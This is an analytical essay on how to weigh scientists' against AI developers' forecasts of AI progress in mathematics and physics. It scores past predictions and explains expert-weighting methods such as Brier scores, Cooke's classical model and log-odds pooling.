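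Some scientists' statements were accurate when made but soon went out of date. Geordie Williamson told MIT Technology Review in June 2025 that mathematicians were "certainly not getting inundated with new theorems at this stage". Sixteen months later, OpenAI released more than 700 papers in one day. In mid-2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Its headline ended "at least not yet", and the essay expressed confidence only about the short term. Anyone who took it as a forecast for the rest of the year would still have been badly surprised.

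Other scientists expected more. Michael Douglas, a physicist at Harvard, told a seminar in March 2025 that systems for assisting with mathematics and for making discoveries on their own seemed likely "to become truly useful in the next few years". Douglas (2025) also reported in *AI in math and theoretical physics* that AI leaders expected artificial general intelligence in two to three years, which he found hard to believe but thought people should prepare for. His own forecast for mathematics came true in well under two years.

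### Forecasts with probabilities

Quotations are a weak test because journalists and readers remember the striking ones. But forecasters who gave probabilities in advance also tended to expect too little of AI, and selective quotation can't explain their errors.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists in several fields estimated long-term risks and the pace of AI progress. On average, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. The specialists did better, but both groups scored far worse than a forecast of 50 percent would have.

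The table shows scores for these forecasts and for others about famous problems. A problem counts as solved once someone has a checked proof, whatever a prize committee decides later.

| Forecast | Made in | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (superforecasters) | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (specialists) | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| AI proves one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 | 2025 | 18% | 0.67 |
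| AI solves the next Millennium Prize Problem | 2025 | 38% | 0.38 |
| Someone solves a further Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | 2026 | 10% | 0.81 |

The third forecast comes from a Manifold market with only 16 traders, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* The fourth comes from *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a question that isinlor posted on the forecasting site Metaculus in 2020 and that 230 people had answered. The Metaculus forecast did best because its question was only about who would solve the next problem, not when.

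Metaculus users were much further off on timing. In late 2025 their median date for the next solution to a prize problem was September 2031, and they gave only a 25% chance of one before October 2028. For the Riemann hypothesis, the median was December 2059, though only 21 people had answered. AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 did no better, giving AI an even chance of solving problems of this kind by about 2050, close to Tao's guess.

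The superforecasters' estimate of 10 percent is the hardest to excuse. Williams reports that they gave it in a 2026 survey that asked about problems other than those already solved, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved before the end of that year.

### Scoring the expert panel

The LEAP panel's best-known forecast about mathematics is harder to score. In summer 2025 the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. AI did so in September 2026, but it may not count under the panel's rules.

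The Clay Institute's two-year wait starts only when a suitable outlet publishes the solution, as Dan Mayland noted in his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute. Even if OpenAI's announcement counted as publication, the wait would end in September 2028, after the panel's first deadline. OpenAI has also said it does not intend to claim the prize. However, an early statement from Clay could be enough for LEAP's question, which does not require the prize itself.

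| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland: 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Median expert: 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Top quarter of experts: 20% or more | 0.64 or less | 0.04 or more |
| Boldest tenth of experts: about 45% or more | about 0.30 or less | about 0.20 or more |

Mayland's score is either the best or the worst in the table, but it is almost unrelated to his view of AI, because he based his 2 percent on the two-year rule. If the Clay Institute recognizes the solution by the end of 2030, his 40 percent for that date will score 0.36 and the median expert's 20 percent will score 0.64.

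The median of 10 percent was too low as a forecast of what AI could do. But the result doesn't show which profession judged AI better, because the professions on the panel gave similar answers. Individuals disagreed much more. LEAP quotes a specialist who wrote that AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Others on the panel thought better versions of existing language models would be enough, and they were right about Navier–Stokes.

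### FrontierMath and other reviews

Forecasters did much better when they predicted a benchmark score one year ahead. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark was 2 percent when the survey opened, and 24 percent after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40 percent, and the actual result was 40.7 percent.

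These respondents were not typical of scientists or the public. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those with such short timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest. Their predictions were slightly less accurate overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

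The survey's other benchmark forecasts were too low in some cases and too high in others. The median respondent expected AI to solve 62 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and it solved 82 percent. On a set of programming problems, the forecast was 88 percent and the result was 80.9 percent. Respondents made their largest error on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized $16 billion, when the companies reached $30.4 billion.

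Longer-range forecasts of FrontierMath scores were much too low. The median LEAP expert expected a best score of 75 percent by the end of 2030. Models had reached 94 percent by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, whose *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Extending the recent trend can work fairly well for a one-year forecast, but over five years a small mistake about the rate of progress grows into a large one.

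Todd's review is the most direct comparison of company leaders with everyone else. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are evidence against dismissing the leaders' forecasts as advertising.

But the review covers a single period, and AI progressed quickly throughout it. Someone who always predicts fast progress will do well in such a period, whatever their reasons. Todd also scored forecasts about AI in general, including company revenue, so the leaders' advantage may not be the same in mathematics or physics.

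### Daniel Litt's bet

In March 2025, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, by itself and at a cost comparable to human experts, papers as good as the best few published in 2025. Litt would judge the quality.

Litt offered three-to-one odds, so he would lose three dollars if AI succeeded for every dollar he would win if it failed. That is a good bet only for someone who thinks AI has less than a 25 percent chance of succeeding. In February 2026 he wrote that he now expected to lose, so his estimate had risen above 50 percent in less than a year. By then he had seen the first First Proof results, but not the later AI results on Erdős's distance conjecture, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine quotes him on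 First Proof: "It's very likely that this technology is bigger than the computer."

The bet remains open until 2030, and its condition is demanding, because a proof of a famous conjecture is not automatically one of the year's best papers, particularly if it consists of 17 million lines of code that no one can read. If Besiroglu wins, a forecast of 25 percent from March 2025 will have a Brier score of 0.56. In the meantime, Litt's change of mind is informative because admitting it went against his financial interest and he had not changed jobs.

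### Developers' failed predictions

Company leaders have also made confident predictions that failed. AI Forecast Ledger, a small website, tracks 11 prominent predictions about AI. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. Three of the four misses were by company leaders:

- Elon Musk of xAI predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
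- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

A success rate of one in five sounds much worse than Todd's "slightly too optimistic", but the ledger collects the most heavily publicized predictions, which tend to be extreme, so it would probably show a low success rate for any profession. Some of its verdicts are also debatable. Altman wrote only that the first agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, and companies were using AI agents to write software that year. Musk's claim failed more clearly. The best models in December 2025 could not yet do what a good mathematician does. First Proof showed this two months later, when public models solved only two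 or three of its ten questions.

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that it might discover new physics in 2026 and almost certainly would within two years. By early December 2026, no AI, including Grok, had led a major discovery in physics. The prediction for 2026 can't be proved wrong, because "might" allows for either outcome. If "might" is taken to mean 50 percent, the prediction would get a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a coin toss. The two-year prediction runs until July 2027.

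Developers were also too cautious at times. Brown and his colleagues didn't expect to solve Navier–Stokes even on the day they started. Thang Luong, who leads a reasoning team at Google DeepMind, told Nature he hoped that "perhaps by 2030" AI and mathematicians could jointly win a Fields Medal. This was a hope, not a forecast, but after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis it looks modest as a statement about AI's ability, though the International Mathematical Union might never give a medal to a machine.

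### When both groups are surprised

The Navier–Stokes result surprised both scientists and developers, so it is little help in judging which group forecasts better. If both had given it a 10 percent chance, their forecasts would have the same squared error, 0.81. If developers had said 10 percent and scientists 5 percent, the errors would be 0.81 and 0.90, a small difference based on one event. Because the developers would have given the result twice the probability, someone who began with no opinion about which group was better should then favour them by two to one, which is far from conclusive.

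A forecast that gave an event a low probability was not necessarily foolish if the event then happened, since events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. Testing whether forecasters are too cautious requires collecting many of their forecasts and comparing the probabilities they gave with how often the events occurred.

For example, suppose scientists give each of ten possible breakthroughs a 10 percent chance and developers give each a 50 percent chance. The developers will average 0.25 whatever happens. The scientists' average depends on the number of breakthroughs:

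| Breakthroughs that happen | Scientists' average | Developers' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Enough breakthroughs happened in 2026 to make low forecasts look bad, but they were not independent tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both became much better at proving theorems within a few months, and one such improvement can settle several famous problems at once. A forecaster who didn't foresee that improvement would have been wrong about all of those problems for the same reason. The five results in the first table therefore count as more than one test but fewer than five.

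### Mathematics and experimental physics

The Navier–Stokes problem concerns equations that engineers use to design aircraft and meteorologists use to predict the weather, but OpenAI's agents needed no laboratory to solve it. They worked out mathematically that the equations can break down, and Lean confirmed the answer in 17 hours. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* explains that, in theory, this breakdown would mean water could spontaneously explode, but that mathematicians and physicists don't believe this could really happen. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, while a real one is made of molecules and can't move infinitely fast. The proof shows where the equations stop describing water, but nobody learned anything new about water itself. The October proof about quantum field theories also involved no new measurement.

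OpenAI ran as many as 10,000 agents at once on Navier–Stokes. An experimental physicist can't use the same method to find a new particle, because 10,000 agents would still have to wait for data from one detector. AI can help design the detector and analyse its data, but the pace of discovery also depends on construction, funding and how rare the particle is. Company leaders' success at predicting progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that they can predict progress in experimental physics.

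People in AI Digest's survey forecast some things much better than others. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was within one percentage point of the result, but the companies' revenue was nearly double what they expected. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. Epoch AI concludes that they were mostly right about benchmarks but had mixed results on AI's effects in the wider world. Experiments depend on much more of the wider world than benchmarks do.

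The best-known forecast about theoretical physics can't be settled yet. In January 2026 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave a 50 percent chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists in two or three years, so the earliest deadline is January 2028. His Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, will be 0.25 whether it happens or not. A physicist who gives the same event a 5 percent chance has a score that depends much more on the outcome. It will be 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.90 if it does, and lower is better.

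## How should a forecaster weigh scientists against developers?

A forecaster should usually give developers more weight on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, and scientists more weight on whether their field will value the results. Neither group has earned much trust in its forecasts for the next 20 years. To get a single probability, the forecaster can split a prediction into parts, weight the groups differently on each and combine the answers, though nobody can yet estimate those weights well.

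### Judging experts from outside their field

Most people can't check a claim about quantum field theory, or one about how quickly models improve during training, so they have to decide which expert to believe. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophy paper on this problem, proposes five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, interests and biases, and past record.

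A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered. That is some evidence that the first expert knows more, though Goldman warns that a practised debater can sound well informed without being so. Jared Kaplan forecast that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists, and the 4gravitons blog raised a detailed objection about university budgets. If nobody answers it, a layperson has some reason to side with the blog on jobs, though not on what AI will be able to do.

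Agreement from other experts counts only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard from the guru learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are. Bayes' rule explains why. If a colleague repeats an expert's claim 80 percent of the time whether or not it is true, the colleague's agreement leaves the odds that the claim is true unchanged. If the colleague checks the claim first, and agrees 80 percent of the time when it is true and 40 percent when it is false, agreement doubles those odds.

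The same reasoning applies to the LEAP experts who relied on Demis Hassabis's statement about the Millennium Prize Problems. Their agreement adds less evidence once a forecaster has counted that statement, but still some, because many of them also considered AI's test results.

Credentials show that someone knows a subject, but not that they can forecast it. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a review of six panels whose members rated one another's expertise. The ratings matched people's experience and publication records, but not how well they estimated unknown quantities. A Fields Medal is excellent evidence that someone can judge a proof, but much weaker evidence that they know when AI will write one. A senior job at OpenAI is similarly weak evidence that someone knows what physicists will find interesting.

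Goldman illustrates the influence of interests with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofits, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that difference could arise because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Scientists and AI developers both have something to gain from their predictions, so a forecaster can rarely choose between them on this basis. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because even widespread agreement within the field won't expose it. Asking people from both groups partly protects against this.

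Goldman thinks past record may be the best evidence of the five. Laypeople can judge an expert's record even in a subject they don't understand, because many claims that only experts can assess today will be easy for anyone to check later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, which laypeople can't assess now but anyone there on the day will be able to check by looking up. Forecasts about AI can become easy to check in the same way. In 2025 few people could judge how close AI was to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, but by the end of 2026 anyone could read that it had solved one.

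A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, questions whether laypeople reliably reach better-justified judgements by assessing the experts. The worry is fair here because very few physicists, mathematicians or AI developers have published enough dated probability forecasts for anyone to score.

### Where experience produces good judgement

Experience improves judgement in some settings and only increases confidence in others. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to distinguish the two. Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails.

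They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who have cared for many sick newborns can meet both conditions, and some recognize an infection before blood tests detect it. Experts who make long-term political forecasts don't meet them. In a 15-year study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated specialists were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

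The psychologists Kahneman and Klein cite a list of professions with genuine expertise that includes physicists and mathematicians, but they also think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, a mathematician who quickly senses that a proof is going wrong may have no special ability to predict what next year's models will prove, and a developer who can tell early that a training run is failing may be a poor judge of what physicists care about. They won't necessarily notice these limits, because people can feel just as confident where they have no real skill.

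The table applies these conditions to the dispute. Its entries are rough judgements, because nobody has measured how well either group does on each question.

| Question | Who gets regular, prompt feedback? |
|---|---|
| Can today's best model solve this well-posed problem? | Anyone in either group who uses the model often |
| What will models be able to do in six months? | Mostly developers, who see new models before release |
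| Will this result matter to physicists or mathematicians? | Mostly scientists, who see which results their colleagues use |
| How many theorists will universities employ in 2036? | Neither group |
| What will AI be able to do in 2046? | Neither group |

Whichever group a forecaster favours, its feedback has gaps. OpenAI's own researchers didn't expect their model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Scientists may wait years to learn whether a paper was important. They also developed their sense of what matters when hard proofs were scarce, so that sense may be less reliable now that AI produces hundreds at a time.

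People can also learn the wrong lesson from quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true. Suvrat Raju's team had a much milder version of this problem when it first marked GPT-6 Astra against faulty solutions.

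### Equal weight for equal judges

It is natural to give equal weight to the opinions of two advisers who seem equally good. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends a version of this rule for people who disagree with each other. Suppose two friends study the same statistics on whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas, and each considers the other just as good at evaluating such claims. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers. Under Elga's rule, if the friends reach opposite conclusions, each should give the other's conclusion as much weight as their own.

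Elga argues that it is absurd to favour one's own answers. Someone who did so could disagree with a friend many times, assume that the friend had made most of the mistakes, and conclude that the friend was a worse judge, even though the disagreements alone are no evidence of who was wrong.

If a physicist gives an event a 10 percent chance, a developer gives it 50 percent, and nothing distinguishes them as judges, a simple average of 30 percent is a reasonable place to start. A common objection to the equal weight view is that it would leave people with hardly any convictions, because intelligent friends disagree about almost everything interesting. Elga thinks the view doesn't have this consequence. The objection is also less troubling for a layperson who starts with no conviction to give up.

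The more serious objection here is that scientists and developers usually differ in ways that affect how likely they are to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists several such factors, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent on the question and bias. Two people can differ on several of these and still be equally likely to be right if their advantages cancel out. Developers know more about unreleased models, and physicists know more about physics. The two groups might be about equally reliable on a broad question, such as whether AI will transform physics by 2030, but probably not on a narrower question about what models will be able to do or which results physicists will value.

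Elga also explains how to use an opinion from someone who lacks information that you have. He imagines that he trusts a weather forecaster completely but has secretly seeded the clouds to make rain. If she gives a 5 percent chance of rain, he should instead adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. In symbols, he should use her P(H | X), the probability of the event H given the extra information X, instead of her P(H).

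Old opinions about AI need the same treatment. A physicist who gave AI a 5 percent chance of something in April 2026 didn't know that agents would soon solve 49 of Raju's 50 problems. It's best to ask the physicist again. If that isn't possible, the forecaster has to guess the physicist's current estimate, using people who have published two estimates as a rough guide. For example, Daniel Litt's estimate of AI's chances in his bet more than doubled in 11 months.

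### Weighting by record

A forecaster can start with Bayes' rule to weigh sources by their past results. Suppose a cautious source gave an event a 10 percent chance, a bold source gave it 50 percent, and the forecaster trusted them equally. If the event happens, the forecaster should give the bold source five times the weight of the cautious one, because it gave the event five times the probability. The next time the two say 10 and 50 percent, their weighted average is 43 percent, compared with 30 percent under equal weights.

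But one event is very little evidence. If the sources give the same probabilities as before to three more events and none happens, each outcome multiplies the odds by 50/90. The odds then fall from 5 to 1 in the bold source's favor to about 0.86 to 1, which puts the cautious source slightly ahead. The bold source might also know nothing and say 50 percent about everything.

Related events make the calculation even less reliable. Suppose one source had given a 10 percent chance, and the other 50 percent, to each of five famous results that AI achieved in mathematics. A forecaster who counted these as five independent tests would favor the source that gave 50 percent by 3,125 to 1. If one improvement in the models produced all five, the right figure would be much closer to 5 to 1.

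This kind of weighting also rewards exaggeration, as Colson and Cooke warn. Suppose a source believes an event has a 70 percent chance, and its future weight will be proportional to the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Reporting 70 percent gives it an expected weight of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 100 percent gives it 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. Lower Brier scores are better, and the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent.

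Roger Cooke developed a more careful method, known as the classical model, in the 1980s and early 1990s. It works as follows:

1. Experts estimate the unknown quantities that the analysts care about. They also answer calibration questions, often about ten, on related quantities whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn.
2. For each quantity, experts give a median and a range that they think has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.
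3. Analysts score each expert's accuracy. An expert whose ranges are right should miss about one true value in ten. Such an expert would miss three or more only 7 percent of the time, and five or more only 0.2 percent of the time, so five misses would produce a very low score.
4. Analysts also give a score for narrow ranges, since a range wide enough to include almost anything is of little use. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, but experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight at all.

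In one study, nine experts estimated the damage that invasive species from ships had done in the Great Lakes. Their answers to 13 calibration questions determined how much weight each expert got, and two experts got all of it. Those two experts' combined answers scored 0.93 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for an equal average of all nine.

That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the analysts used the same questions to choose the weights and to test them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, report a fairer test on 49 studies. They set the weights with about 80 percent of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the studies.

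They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95 percent of the shuffled panels. If the differences were just luck, this should have happened in only two or three.

Only 133 of the 516 experts passed a standard test of accuracy, which is a good reason to ask for experts' track records instead of relying on their reputations. However, the 49 studies were about subjects such as volcanoes, disease and sea level, not AI, and Cooke co-authored both evaluations of his own method.

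Someone could apply the method to this dispute fairly easily by asking 50 physicists and 50 developers to each answer 20 questions that will be settled within six months, such as the best score on a new benchmark or the share of new physics preprints that acknowledge AI. The questions would need to resemble the ones the forecaster cares about. A group that predicted benchmark scores well would deserve more weight on questions about AI's abilities, but not on questions about what physicists will find important.

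### How many opinions is a crowd worth?

Fifty people who agree can provide much less evidence than 50 independent sources. They may have read the same announcements or tried the same chatbot in the same month. They would then share some error, which averaging their answers can't remove.

A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n people each make errors with variance σ² (a measure of the errors' typical size), and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m completely independent answers would have a variance of σ²/m. The group is therefore worth

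m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. For 50 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, this is 50/15.7, or about three.

| People asked | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of people would be worth only about 3.3 independent ones (1/0.3). Asking people who make different mistakes is more useful. If errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a group of 25 physicists and within a group of 25 developers, and the two groups' errors are uncorrelated, the 50 people are together worth about six independent ones.

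The real correlation is unknown for both groups, and physicists' errors are probably somewhat related to developers' errors because both groups see the same published results. But the formula is still a good reason not to automatically favor the larger group. A poll of 1,000 mathematicians might deserve hardly more weight than a careful survey of 50.

### A worked example

A forecaster can split a prediction into parts and trust each group on the part it knows best. Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2028, AI will complete a particular calculation in quantum gravity without human help, and physicists will judge the result important. All the probabilities and weights in this example are invented.

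| | Scientists | Developers | Developers' weight | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: AI does the calculation unaided | 50% | 90% | 0.7 | 82% |
| Importance: if it does, physicists judge the result important | 20% | 60% | 0.3 | 30% |
| Both happen | 10% | 54% | | 25% |

The combined column uses log-odds pooling, which averages the logarithms of the odds. For ability, the scientists' 50 percent is odds of 1, with a natural logarithm of 0. The developers' 90 percent is odds of 9, with a natural logarithm of 2.20. The weighted average is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2.20 = 1.54. This converts back to odds of about 4.66, or a probability of 4.66/5.66 = 0.82.

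For importance, the log odds are −1.39 for the scientists and 0.41 for the developers. With 0.7 of the weight on the scientists, the average is −0.85, which corresponds to odds of 0.43 and a probability of 0.30. Multiplying this probability by 0.82 gives 0.25.

The question about importance has to begin with "if AI does the calculation". Otherwise, a physicist who doubts that AI can do it would give a lower answer, and the forecaster would count that doubt twice.

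The result changes with the weights:

| Developers' weight on ability | Developers' weight on importance | Probability that both happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 31% |

In this example, the weights on importance affect the answer most. Raising the developers' weight on importance from 0.3 to 0.7 moves the answer from 25 to 38 percent, while lowering their weight on ability from 0.7 to 0.3 moves it only from 25 to 20 percent. A forecaster with limited time should therefore find out more about how physicists judge results, even though the public argument is mostly about what AI can do.

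Splitting the question lets a forecaster weight the two groups differently on each part and see which part they disagree about. Splitting by itself barely changes the answer. With equal weights it gives 28 percent, while pooling the two groups' overall answers of 10 and 54 percent gives 27.

Some forecasters would rather average the probabilities directly, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends. In its example, one expert gives an event a 10 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent. The simple average is 5.5 percent, while log-odds pooling gives 3.2 percent. The simple average makes sense if one of the experts is right and the forecaster has no idea which. Log-odds pooling gives more weight to very low and very high probabilities, which helps if the experts have good reasons for them and hurts if they are overconfident. In the quantum gravity example, the choice makes no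 practical difference, because averaging the probabilities with the same weights gives 78 and 32 percent, whose product is also 25 percent.

### When to make a pooled forecast more extreme

Forecasters sometimes extremize a pooled probability, which means pushing it further from 50 percent by multiplying its log-odds by a number greater than 1.

Extremizing a pooled forecast, which means moving it further from 50 percent, is justified when people have different evidence supporting the same conclusion. Suppose a physicist and a developer both start at 50 percent, and each learns something from a separate source that makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour. Each now says 75 percent, and pooling their answers also gives 75. But someone who knew both facts would have odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent, which is what doubling the pooled log-odds gives. If both had learned the same fact, 75 percent would already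 be right, and extremizing would count the fact twice.

A good record can also justify extremizing, which means moving a forecast further from 50 percent. If a group's pooled forecasts of 70 percent have come true 85 percent of the time over many unrelated questions, a forecaster can reasonably raise the group's next 70 percent forecast.

Neither reason is strong in this dispute. Scientists and developers share much of their evidence, and there is no long record of pooled forecasts from the two groups. Extremizing would also have made some recent errors worse. Doubling the log-odds of the superforecasters' 10 percent forecast for a further Millennium Prize solution in 2026 would have lowered it to 1.2 percent and raised their Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98.

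### A short procedure

Kaplan's forecast is a useful one to practise on. He gave a 50 percent chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists and write papers as good as Edward Witten's.

1. **Fix the definition.** "Mostly replaced" could refer to who writes the papers or to who has a job. A forecaster could ask whether, by the end of 2028, theorists who don't know who wrote a set of papers will rate AI's as highly as Witten's. A separate question could be whether universities will advertise less than half as many posts in theoretical physics as they did in 2025.
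2. **Date each opinion.** Kaplan and the physicists who replied to him in the same article spoke before GPT-6 Astra existed. The forecaster should look for newer statements from them, or estimate what they would say now.
3. **Check which model each person used.** Scores on Raju's problems differed greatly between models in the same month. Someone who hasn't tried a leading model recently deserves less weight on what AI can do, but may still be an excellent judge of what matters in physics.
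4. **Split the question.** One part is whether AI will write papers of Witten's quality. The other is whether, if it does, universities will cut posts that quickly.
5. **Weight by record.** Developers have a somewhat better record on AI's abilities in mathematics, but it rests on a few related events, so a weight of about 0.7 is more sensible than 0.95. On university posts, people who study academic hiring may deserve more weight than either group. The forecaster should choose the weights before calculating the answer, and then keep to them. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies in which simple formulas did better than professionals' judgement in 63 and worse in only 8. They attribute much of this advantage to consistency.
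6. **Leave the range wide.** The forecaster should try several sets of weights and report the spread as well as a best estimate. In the quantum gravity example, that might be 25 percent, with anything from 10 to 54 percent still defensible. Klein's "premortem" can help to find what the calculation has missed. The forecaster imagines that it is January 2029 and the forecast was badly wrong, then spends two minutes writing down every reason why.
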